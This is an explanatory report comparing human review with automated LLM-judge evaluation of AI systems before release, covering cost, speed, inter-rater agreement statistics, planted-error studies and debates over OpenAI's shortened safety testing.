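# Human review and automated evaluation of AI systems before release: speed, cost, error and trust

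## What is being decided, and what are the two ways of checking?

Before an organisation releases an AI system, someone has to judge whether it is good and safe enough for its users. The deployment decision is the choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw the system, and two kinds of checking inform it. In human review, people read, score or probe the system's outputs. In automated evaluation, software runs the tests and scores the results without a person reading each one. The scoring software is often itself a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. There are few settled methods. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comment on a draft guide and described consistent practices as only starting to appear.

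A public body may have to decide whether to launch an AI assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. The US government made a decision of this kind in 2026. On 29 September the White House launched America.gov, a chat service operated by the General Services Administration. Scribner reported in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026) that the service gives AI-generated answers with links to official websites. Its subjects include benefits, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026).

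An official who signs off such a service needs to know how often it will be wrong and in what way. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a series by Propel, a company that builds products for people on food stamps (the federal SNAP programme), gives one example of a harmful error, in which the assistant tells an eligible person that they are ineligible. That person may never apply, and the agency would not hear about it. The official also needs to know whether the assistant declines the questions it should decline, and whether it serves some groups worse than others. Priorities vary. The experts consulted for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a project with a Dutch government organisation, ranked social bias and energy consumption highest, above factual accuracy.

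### Three jobs, two kinds of worker

Evaluation consists of writing the test cases, grading the outputs, and deciding what the grades mean for release. A person or a machine can do each of these jobs. The words "human" and "automated" usually describe only the grading, so an evaluation called "automated" may still rely on people to write the test cases and decide what the grades mean.

Test cases are a good example. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a plan to test a chatbot that handles administrative cases. Privacy and legal constraints rule out using real conversations, so the researchers intend to create synthetic ones and have case workers review and refine them. A language model can also write test questions in bulk. The practitioner guide *AI Evals* (hamel.dev) recommends this mainly for teams that have no real traffic yet.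 It warns that generated questions often miss the quirks of legal or medical material and cannot show how often a failure will occur in use.

Software can also make part of the release decision, for instance by blocking a launch whenever a critical check fails, but someone still has to choose which checks are critical. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. Teaching experts supplied model conversations and helped write the grading criteria. Experts, developers and an LLM then shared the grading, while the team debated thresholds and what to do when human and automated scores disagreed. Neither "human" nor "automated" describes that process well. Similarly, a supplier who reports that "people evaluated the system" hasn't said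 who chose the questions or set the pass mark.

### The forms that grading takes

In the most formal kind of human review, experts score outputs against a rubric, a set of written criteria. In the e-government plan, people score each conversation on whether the outcome is legally correct, whether the chatbot interpreted the citizen's information faithfully, and how clear and efficient the exchange was. A detailed rubric can narrow what reviewers notice. The hamel.dev guide therefore advises reading a batch of outputs before writing a rubric, and expecting the criteria to change.

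Informal spot checks are at the other end. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) describes how a physician asked the chatbot 37 health questions within about a day of its launch. Propel's in-house expert tries every new model on one favourite question, the SNAP asset limit. Federal rules set a dollar figure, but by Propel's count in early 2025 only 13 states still imposed a limit generally. An answer that gives only the federal figure is therefore accurate but misleads most applicants, which a knowledgeable person spots in seconds. A spot check cannot provide an error rate, however, because one person's favourite questions are not a sample of what the public will ask.

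Two other forms of human review are red teaming and pilots. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail or misbehave, to find its faults before others do. A pilot is a limited release to real users, and its results inform the decision on full deployment. A pilot can show what experts can only guess at, such as whether a worried applicant understands the reply.

The simplest automated method is answer matching, which compares an output with a stored answer. One test from Propel describes a person who lost a job two months ago, has $10,000 in the bank and wants to know if they can get food stamps. The model may reply only "yes", "no" or "refuse". The expected reply is "no" for Texas and "yes" for California, where few applicants face an asset limit. Restricting the replies makes grading trivial, but the test does not check the paragraph of advice that a citizen would read.

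Code checks can handle freer text. If a question asks for the maximum monthly benefit for one person, a few lines of Python can search the answer for "$292", the correct figure in early 2025. Rules like this cost little to run and give the same result every time, but that result can easily be wrong. A check that looks for the word "eliminated" in an answer about asset limits would fail a correct answer that used other words and pass a wrong one that contained it.

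Automated red teaming sends hostile or forbidden requests in bulk. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, gives refusal testing as an example of red teaming that software can do. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) ran a refusal test on public-service chatbots, using questions that a government chatbot must not answer. One chatbot had no programming interface, so the researchers had to type in each question and collect each answer by hand. They cut the set to 61 questions to make that feasible.

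### How an LLM judge works

None of these automated checks can tell whether a paragraph of free text gets the substance right. For that, evaluators use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade the outputs of another AI system. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, treat each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. They had reason to: across the 37 models they tried, the best prompt depended heavily on the model. A typical judge works like this:

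1. A person writes a prompt template. It contains an instruction, the rubric, the required output format and empty slots for the material to grade.
2. A program fills the slots with one user's question and the tested system's answer. Where the verdict turns on facts, the program adds evidence, such as a reference answer or the relevant page of a policy manual.
3. The model generates a verdict, commonly one of two labels such as "pass" and "fail", together with a written reason.
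4. The program extracts the verdict, records it and goes on to the next answer.
5. People compare a sample of the verdicts with human labels before they rely on the rest.

Even the extraction can go wrong. Biskupski and Kleber kept only models that returned readable output at least 90 percent of the time, which excluded seven of the 37.

Propel used a language model as a judge to check whether replies to a person who had received a $3,000 overpayment letter were written at a sixth-grade reading level. The judge failed one reply and listed terms it considered too formal, including "eligibility notices", "procedures" and "correspondence". Propel's expert read the replies and agreed with the verdicts. A reason like this makes a verdict quick to check, but it is generated text and may not reflect what produced the verdict. Some evaluators use a second model call to review the first judge's reasoning,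 or have several judges vote as an LLM jury.

### Measuring the evaluator

Human and automated graders both make mistakes. Counting those mistakes requires a reference standard, which is a set of verdicts treated as correct. The standard is usually the consensus of several experts, though in practice it often relies on fewer people. For example, a single annotator labelled all 534 items in Biskupski and Kleber's datasets. The hamel.dev guide recommends using a single expert at most small and medium-sized companies, because one person can settle disagreements quickly.

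That advice works poorly in a benefits agency. Propel's *Beyond Average* shows how a legal aid attorney, an eligibility worker and a programme director might each interpret five synthetic SNAP files, each with a real ambiguity in the rules. The three readers are written personas, so the exercise does not measure how often real officials disagree, but it illustrates the risk that a reference standard from one expert will reflect the outlook of that expert's job.

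An evaluator measured against a reference standard can make two kinds of error. A false pass is an unacceptable output marked acceptable, and the false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable outputs marked this way. A false alarm is an acceptable output marked unacceptable, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs marked this way. Suppose experts judge 10 answers bad and 100 good. An evaluator that rejects eight of the bad answers and passes 95 of the good ones has a false-pass rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. False alarms waste reviewers' time and may delay a launch, while false passes reach the public.

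Often there is no reference standard, only two graders to compare with each other. The obvious statistic is the share of answers on which they agree, and it can badly mislead. Imagine two reviewers who each pass 90 of the same 100 answers and who agree on 86:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 83 | 7 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 7 | 3 |

Two reviewers who each passed 90 percent of answers at random would both pass 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that chance level, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

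kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

The table shows why the figure is so low. Of the 17 answers that at least one reviewer objected to, both objected to only three. If each reviewer had passed 50 answers instead of 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 86 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.72. Most answers from a system near release are acceptable, so raw agreement will be high almost regardless of how well the graders spot the bad ones.

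For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from the items rated and not from differences between raters or noise. If real differences between answers account for 60 percent of the variance, differences in raters' harshness for 10 percent and noise for 30 percent, the ICC is 0.6. Some versions leave out differences in harshness, which would raise the ICC in this example to 0.67, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

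### One answer or the whole system

A release decision usually depends on how the system performs overall rather than on any single answer. An evaluator that is unreliable on single answers can still estimate overall performance well if its errors cancel. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are acceptable. A judge wrongly passes 40 of the 100 bad answers and wrongly fails 40 of the 900 good ones. Despite these 80 mistakes, the judge reports the correct pass rate of 90 percent.

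The cancellation is fragile. If *p* is the true share of acceptable answers, *a* the false-alarm rate and *f* the false-pass rate, then

measured pass rate = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In the example, *a* is about 4.4 percent and *f* is 40 percent, and the two kinds of mistake balance only because *p*, the share of acceptable answers, is 90 percent. The same judge would report 79 percent for a worse assistant with 70 percent acceptable answers, and 94 percent for a better one with 98 percent. Hybrid evaluation, a planned division of work in which automated evaluation covers the large volume of answers and people review a chosen part, can measure and correct this distortion.

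Without such a check, evaluators are relying on luck. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that popular remedies for judge error, including juries and averaged scores, rest on the unstated assumption that judges are perfect or that their errors cancel. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly complains that most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it using rules of thumb.

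Evidence on whether errors cancel in practice is mixed. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of LLM judges on mathematics problems, found them dependable for ranking models but advised against relying fully on individual verdicts in fields like law and health care. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five LLM judges grade the same 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on single contests, with a median kappa of 0.22. On the ranking of nine systems, the judges differed widely. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

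Two of the judges had kappas of about 0.3 or less but still picked the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairings where voters clearly had one, because their disagreements with individual voters largely averaged out. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached a clear conclusion in 14 of those pairings and picked the voters' favourite in seven. Its verdicts leaned strongly towards one company's systems, a bias that collecting more verdicts would not remove. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a good match on rankings is easier to achieve when the systems differ widely in quality, so even a good match deserves some suspicion.

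A benefits agency usually has to decide whether a single assistant meets a pass mark. This is harder than ranking several, because a judge can rank systems correctly and still get their scores wrong. In the worked example, the judge estimated that the three assistants answered 79, 90 and 94 percent of questions correctly, when the true figures were 70, 90 and 98. An agency that relied on this judge and set a pass mark of 75 percent would have wrongly released the worst assistant.

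## How much faster and cheaper is automated evaluation?

An LLM judge can grade an output for about a thousandth of what a physician charges. The saving on a whole evaluation is smaller because people still have to set up and check the judge, and the saving on a whole release may be smaller still.

### The price of one verdict

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the time and cost of human and automated grading on the same task. Language models had summarised three to five earlier visits for each of 200 patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals, to prepare a doctor for an appointment. Seven physicians scored the summaries, though not every physician scored all 200. They used the PDSQI-9, a nine-item rubric covering qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. A physician took about 600 seconds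 to score one summary.

The researchers developed their LLM judges on 160 of the summaries and held back 40 for testing. Each judge received the same material as the physicians, including the patient's notes and the specialty of the doctor who would use the summary. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini model with five scored examples in its prompt. It took 22 seconds per summary and cost about 5 US cents. The researchers put the cost of a physician's reading at $50, which is 10 minutes at a consulting rate of $300 an hour. The judge was therefore about 27 times as fast and cost about a thousandth as much.

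The judge's scores also tracked the physicians' scores closely, with an ICC of 0.818 (95 percent confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). That figure slightly overstates the agreement. It compares the median of the seven physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge, but the 22 seconds and 5 cents cover only one run. This version of the ICC also ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than another, and the judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point on a five-point scale. An agency with a fixed pass mark would have to correct for that difference.

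Spending more on automation did not raise the ICC. When several o3-mini agents discussed each summary before scoring it, the process took 69 seconds and cost 16 cents, and the ICC fell to 0.768. A single o3-mini without the examples reached 0.803 in 16 seconds for 2 cents.

The estimates below apply the same prices to 10,000 outputs. The estimate for double review assumes that two physicians read every output and a third spends ten minutes on each of the 20 percent where the first two disagree.

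| Method | Working hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One physician reads each output | 1,667 | $500,000 |
| Two physicians, with a third to adjudicate | 3,667 | $1,100,000 |
| LLM judge, one run | 61 | $500 |
| LLM judge, median of seven runs | 428 | $3,500 |

The gap in calendar time can be even wider. Ten full-time physicians would take about a month to read everything once. Fifty copies of the judge running in parallel would finish in about 75 minutes, if the provider allows that much traffic.

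The thousandfold ratio is due largely to the physicians' fees. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, compiled approximate prices per 1,000 items from earlier work: $10 to $50 for an LLM judge, $1,000 or more for human evaluation, and one cent for exact answer matching. The hospital judge, at $50 per 1,000, is at the top of Commey's range for LLM judges. The physicians cost $50,000 per 1,000, fifty times Commey's minimum for human evaluation. An agency can start estimating its own saving from what its reviewers earn and how long they need for each output. That time varies a great deal, and on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work products, experts needed an hour or more per comparison.

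The gain also shrinks when people stay involved. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a medical question-answering project in which LLM assistance cut the clinician effort for evaluation from about six hours to about 35 minutes. This tenfold saving is probably a more realistic expectation for a team that wants a person to see the results.

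### Prices since 2025

The hospital prices are already out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for grading welfare advice or patient summaries may differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

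If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the $500 run would cost about $38. The agency would save $462, enough to pay for about an hour and a half of a physician's time. Cheaper models therefore do little to reduce the total cost of an evaluation like this one, because most of the remaining cost is for human work.

### What the per-item price leaves out

Human graders and LLM judges both need a rubric, but an LLM judge needs a more explicit one. Croxford and colleagues warn against labels that clash with their scales, such as an item called "Implausible" on which a score of 5 means highly plausible. Their own rubric came from an earlier study, in which experts agreed on the items through structured rounds of consultation and physicians then tested the rubric.

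The physician labels behind the 5-cent verdicts cost far more than running the automated judge. If all seven physicians had read all 200 summaries, labelling would have taken 233 hours and cost $70,000 at the study's own rate. The real figure was lower because some physicians skipped some summaries. Genovese and colleagues report that three clinicians took 1,618 hours to label 13,290 statements for a test of VeriFact, a system that checks clinical text against a patient's records.

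According to hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), an LLM judge needs 100 or more labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and domain experts. The article recommends simple code checks wherever they work, and LLM judges only for problems that a team will work on repeatedly.

The maintenance is necessary because a judge must be validated again with fresh human labels when either the judge or the assistant under test changes. Commey notes that providers often update their models, sometimes without an explicit new version number, so the model behind an agency's rented judge may have changed since the agency measured its errors. When the assistant changes, a judge that caught the old version's mistakes may miss new kinds.

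Confidential material adds the cost of secure hosting. The Wisconsin team ran o3-mini inside its health system's own protected cloud, and noted that many health systems may lack one. It ran smaller open models on its own servers and listed their price per evaluation as $0.00, which leaves out the cost of the servers and their two high-end Nvidia H100 processors. Training one of these models, Mixtral 8×22B, used the processors for 24 hours for a single run of the first method and 60 hours for a single run of the second. Together, the two methods raised the model's ICC only from 0.733 to 0.746.

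Agents are expensive to test because they carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, and a grader may have to go through the whole log. The material for one patient summary came to about 9,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually bill. If price rises in proportion to length, a log of 500,000 tokens would cost about a dollar to grade even in the 2-cent configuration. The agency also pays for the agent's own run, and has to repeat it because the same task can turn out differently each time. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen while the price of a given level of performance fell. One likely reason is that evaluators keep moving to newer models and longer tasks, which offsets the saving.

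### When is human review cheaper?

A judge pays for itself once the savings on individual outputs cover the cost of setting it up:

break-even volume = set-up cost / (human cost per output − judge cost per output)

Suppose that a team already has a rubric and wants 100 labelled outputs to validate a judge. Two reviewers read each one, and a third settles the 20 on which they disagree, which makes 220 readings. Add 40 hours of technical work at $100 an hour. These are illustrative assumptions, with the judge at 5 cents per output:

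| Human cost per output | Labelling | Total set-up | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (physician, 10 minutes at $300 an hour) | $11,000 | $15,000 | about 300 |
| $8.33 (caseworker, 10 minutes at $50 an hour) | $1,833 | $5,833 | about 700 |
| $1 (Commey's minimum) | $220 | $4,220 | about 4,400 |

The break-even volume is lowest where reviewers are most expensive. Their labels cost more, but each output the judge evaluates in their place also saves more. Where reviewers are cheap, technical work is most of the upfront cost, and it takes thousands of outputs to recover that cost.

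For a small one-off check, human review is cheaper. A team with only 100 outputs to assess could review them all in the time it would take to label a validation set for an automated judge. The physician who put 37 health questions to America.gov, for example, didn't need an automated judge.

An automated judge can cost more than human review for a single test but less if the test is repeated. Testing 200 outputs once costs $10,000 with physicians as reviewers and about $15,000 with a new judge. If the team repeats the test after each of five changes to the assistant, human review costs $60,000 in total. The judge costs about $43,000 if the team revalidates it every time on 50 fresh outputs with the same double reading, or about $21,000 if it revalidates only once. Upkeep can therefore exceed the original set-up cost. A team that skips revalidation saves money partly by accepting an unmeasured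 risk of error.

All these calculations assume that an automated judge's verdict is worth as much as an expert's. If the judge lets more bad answers through, the comparison should count the extra harm against it.

### Does faster grading mean a faster release?

A release might take 12 weeks: three to write test cases, four to grade the outputs, three to fix faults and two to decide whether to release. An automated judge that grades everything in an hour would cut the total to about eight weeks, and a faster judge would save less than one more hour.

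The saving grows if the team has to test again after each fix. Two more rounds of human grading would add eight weeks, while two more automated rounds would add hours. Even a small change is often worth retesting. Commey added generic instructions that developers would expect to be harmless to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model. The model then passed nine of 30 cases, down from 26, on a test of whether its answers cited and followed the supplied documents. A team with only a monthly human review could easily have shipped that change before anyone noticed the drop.

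But large automated runs also create work for people. If a judge fails 10 percent of 10,000 outputs, the team has 1,000 failures to understand. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 167 hours. The team can sample the failures or group similar ones, but someone still has to work out what went wrong before anyone can fix it.

Deciding whether to release a model can take time beyond the grading itself. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Outside review also takes time to arrange. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators'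 independence and the state of the science. Starting earlier can limit the delay. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, though *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had not named a partner or set terms of access.

### Shorter testing periods at OpenAI

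A company can also use faster grading to justify a shorter testing period. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for its newer o3 model. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

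OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated tests. It said it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Goldbach (2025) reproduces the reply from the Financial Times.

Both accounts may be accurate, because they concern different parts of the work. Automation speeds up existing tests, while the critics' most specific complaint was about tests that take a long time to prepare. To find out whether someone could use a model to make biological weapons, evaluators may give it extra training on specialist data and bring in outside experts to judge the result. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that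 OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do such extra training and that its reports were open about its methods. This answer defends OpenAI's choice of tests but doesn't show that it ran the slower ones on its newer models.

The number of days alone is weak evidence that testing became less thorough, since a week of automated testing in 2025 could have covered more cases than months of manual work on GPT-4. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI ran on each model and which it dropped.

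Complaints about pace have continued despite the efficiency gains. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that it rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, faster tests would not have helped much, because the company could have used the time saved to launch sooner.

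## How often do human reviewers disagree or err?

Two experts who grade the same output often reach different verdicts, and people who check an AI's work can miss many of its mistakes. Yet cost comparisons usually treat the expert's verdict as correct and measure how cheaply software can reproduce it.

### Experts judging work in their own occupation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to compare work from their own field. The 220 assignments covered 44 occupations. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some from AI models and some from human professionals, and ranked the deliverables. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

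The researchers scored a preference for the AI's work as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement. By this measure, two experts agreed 71 percent of the time and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. The automated grader's margin over chance was therefore about three quarters of the experts' margin.

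Reviewers agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. An agency that tests a system close to release should expect its reviewers to disagree more than they did over early prototypes.

Another qualified professional measured against single experts would also score about 71 percent, so that is a practical ceiling for any grader measured this way. The automated grader falls about five points short of that ceiling, although it is 34 points short of a perfect score.

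A grader could agree with experts more than 71 percent of the time by predicting what most of them would say. Leaving ties aside, if 82.3 percent of experts favour the same side on every assignment, two random experts agree about 71 percent of the time (0.823² + 0.177²), while a grader that always sides with the majority agrees with 82 percent of them. If instead experts are unanimous on 42 percent of assignments and split evenly on the rest, two experts again agree 71 percent of the time, but no grader can do better, because any verdict on an evenly split assignment contradicts half the experts. The highest agreement rate a grader could reach is therefore between 71 and 82 percent.

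An AI judge's score also depends on which human verdict it has to match, so a supplier could truthfully advertise different numbers for the same judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent.

### Do clinicians agree any better?

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built MedHELM, a large set of medical tests for language models, and compared its LLM jury with clinicians on 56 outputs. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the clinicians' average of 0.43 with each other. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in Nature Medicine, attributes the modest figures to the "inherent subjectivity" of clinical assessment and argues that the jury can stand in for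 clinicians, whose time is scarce.

The evidence for that is thin. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and from 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians, so either could be ahead. The jury did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52) and worse on notes of consultations (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, cannot assess whether the medicine is right. It still scored slightly higher than the clinicians, at 0.44 overall, so matching clinicians' agreement with each other is not a demanding standard on a task like this.

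*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM jury with a second group of humans. Panels of two senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg, then scored one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. A separate human panel re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses, and a jury of three models scored all 300. The table shows how closely each matched the original panels. Rank correlation measures whether two graders put the diagnoses in the same order, and weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa adjusted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

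| Dimension | Rank correlation, LLM jury | Rank correlation, second panel | Weighted kappa, LLM jury | Weighted kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury is ahead in every row, but some of the kappa gaps are tiny and there were only 30 cases. The second panel also didn't have the patients' records and, like the jury, could only compare the AI's diagnosis with the first panel's. Its scores may therefore understate what doctors with full information would achieve. The jury was also about one point stricter than the original panels, which a rank correlation doesn't measure, and the researchers had to recalibrate its scores.

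The original panels may have been wrong too. The two most senior panels re-examined the 20 cases in which the models and the first panels disagreed most, and Bassett and colleagues report that the results favoured the models. Because those cases were the most extreme, the panels' overall error rate can't be estimated from them. But a consensus of two specialists, at about $40 a case, is the kind of verdict normally used as a reference standard.

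Experts agree more on some questions than on others. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) found "almost perfect" agreement among experts who looked for errors in patient letters at a German university hospital. When experts there chose which of two discharge summaries was more complete, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.51. Deciding whether two data entries refer to the same thing is even more clear-cut than finding errors, and two annotators in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.90 on that task.

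### Low agreement on yes/no safety questions

Agreement can also vary within one rubric. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), audiologists scored 116 simulated consultations, half conducted by an AI system and half by practising audiologists. Two of four raters scored each consultation without knowing whether an AI or a human had conducted it. On 14 quality items, such as history-taking and shared decision-making, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. The median was 0.45, so typically less than half the variation in one rater's scores came from differences between consultations. On seven yes/no safety items, the ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.33.

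Part of the reason is that most answers were "yes", which lowers the ICC much as it lowers Cohen's kappa. Suppose two raters disagree on eight of 100 consultations, which contributes a variance of 0.04. If half of all answers are "yes", the total variance is 0.25 and the ICC is 0.84. If 94 percent are "yes", the total variance is only 0.056 and the ICC falls to 0.29. This is why the item on appropriate follow-up had an ICC of 0.33 even though pairs of raters agreed on 83 to 100 percent of consultations.

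That explanation doesn't cover every item. One item asked whether the consultation escalated the case appropriately, for instance by referring the patient onward. About a third of the answers were "no", so there was plenty of variation, but the ICC was still only 0.21. The published averages imply that the two raters disagreed on 23 of the AI's 58 consultations and both answered "no" on only one. The AI's failure rate on escalation was therefore 2 percent if both raters must answer "no", 22 percent if each rating counts separately and 41 percent if one "no" is enough. An agency that asks a single reviewer to judge a safety question like this would get a failure rate but wouldn't learn how much it depends on the reviewer.

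### What do more reviewers buy?

The usual remedy is to average several reviewers. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, noise and differences in harshness make up the other 1 − *r* of the variation, and averaging *k* raters divides that part by *k*. The reliability of the average is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of *k* raters = *k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

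The table shows it applied to the median quality item and the median safety item in the audiology study. The costs are calculated at $50 per reading, the physician's price in the Wisconsin study of patient summaries.

| Reviewers per output | Quality item (*r* = 0.45) | Safety item (*r* = 0.19) | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.19 | $50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.41 | $150 |
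| 5 | 0.80 | 0.54 | $250 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.62 | $350 |

On the quality item, the second reviewer adds 0.17 to reliability and the seventh adds about 0.02. Reaching 0.90 would take 11 reviewers. Three is a reasonable compromise for many purposes. The Wisconsin study used seven physicians, which gave it a much more reliable standard for judging its LLM judge than one doctor could have. On the safety item, seven reviewers are still less reliable than three are on the quality item, and rewriting a vague question may improve reliability more than adding reviewers.

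The formula is valid only if raters make their mistakes independently. If all seven believe the same outdated rule, their average will be consistently wrong. Differences in harshness also matter more when an agency has a fixed pass mark. Two of the audiology raters gave the AI's consultations average scores of 4.8 and 3.7 out of 5, though they did not score all the same consultations. With a pass mark of 4, the system would have passed on one rater's scores and failed on the other's. Both scored the AI well above the human audiologists, so the comparison between the AI and the audiologists was much more reliable than the AI's absolute score.

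Pooling also improves automated graders, which makes some comparisons between people and machines uneven. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* checked whether summaries of hospital records contained key facts. A single physician agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.67, and a jury of ten language models agreed at 0.81. The jury did far better than any of its members alone. Comparing the ten models with a panel of physicians would be fairer, though an agency that can afford only one physician may still prefer the jury.

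### How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

Researchers can estimate how many faults reviewers overlook by planting known errors. Agreement statistics cannot show this, because all the reviewers may overlook the same fault. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an LLM judge's scores for teaching videos and had 12 experts check them. The experts watched each video and scored it themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The planted scores were at least two points away from the ones they replaced, on a five-point scale.

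When the experts checked the judge's scores, they missed 56 percent of the 26 planted errors (the false-pass rate) and objected to 10 percent of the correct scores (the false-alarm rate). Conditions were favourable because the experts had already formed an opinion, they had instructions to verify and not copy, and the researchers had discarded any planted error that someone could not confirm from the video alone. However, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so reviewers might do better on hard facts such as a benefit amount.

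If three such reviewers worked independently and one objection was enough to flag a score, they would catch 82 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 27 percent of the correct scores. In practice they would probably catch fewer errors, since reviewers tend to miss the same difficult ones.

Mistakes in published papers give indirect evidence of what human reviewers miss. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen AI papers and confirmed 263 mistakes, 86 of which they considered substantive. The checker found only 60 percent of the mistakes planted in a separate test, so the papers probably contained more. Peer reviewers don't usually check every formula, though, and a reviewer with a narrower task might catch a larger share. Genovese and colleagues describe a similar case in medical question-answering, where human reviewers missed that an answer wrongly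 included non-asthma drugs and an LLM judge caught it.

Human checking can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. AI reviewers have this difficulty too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that the seven errors every AI system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers, so the experiment cannot show whether humans or AI systems find more errors.

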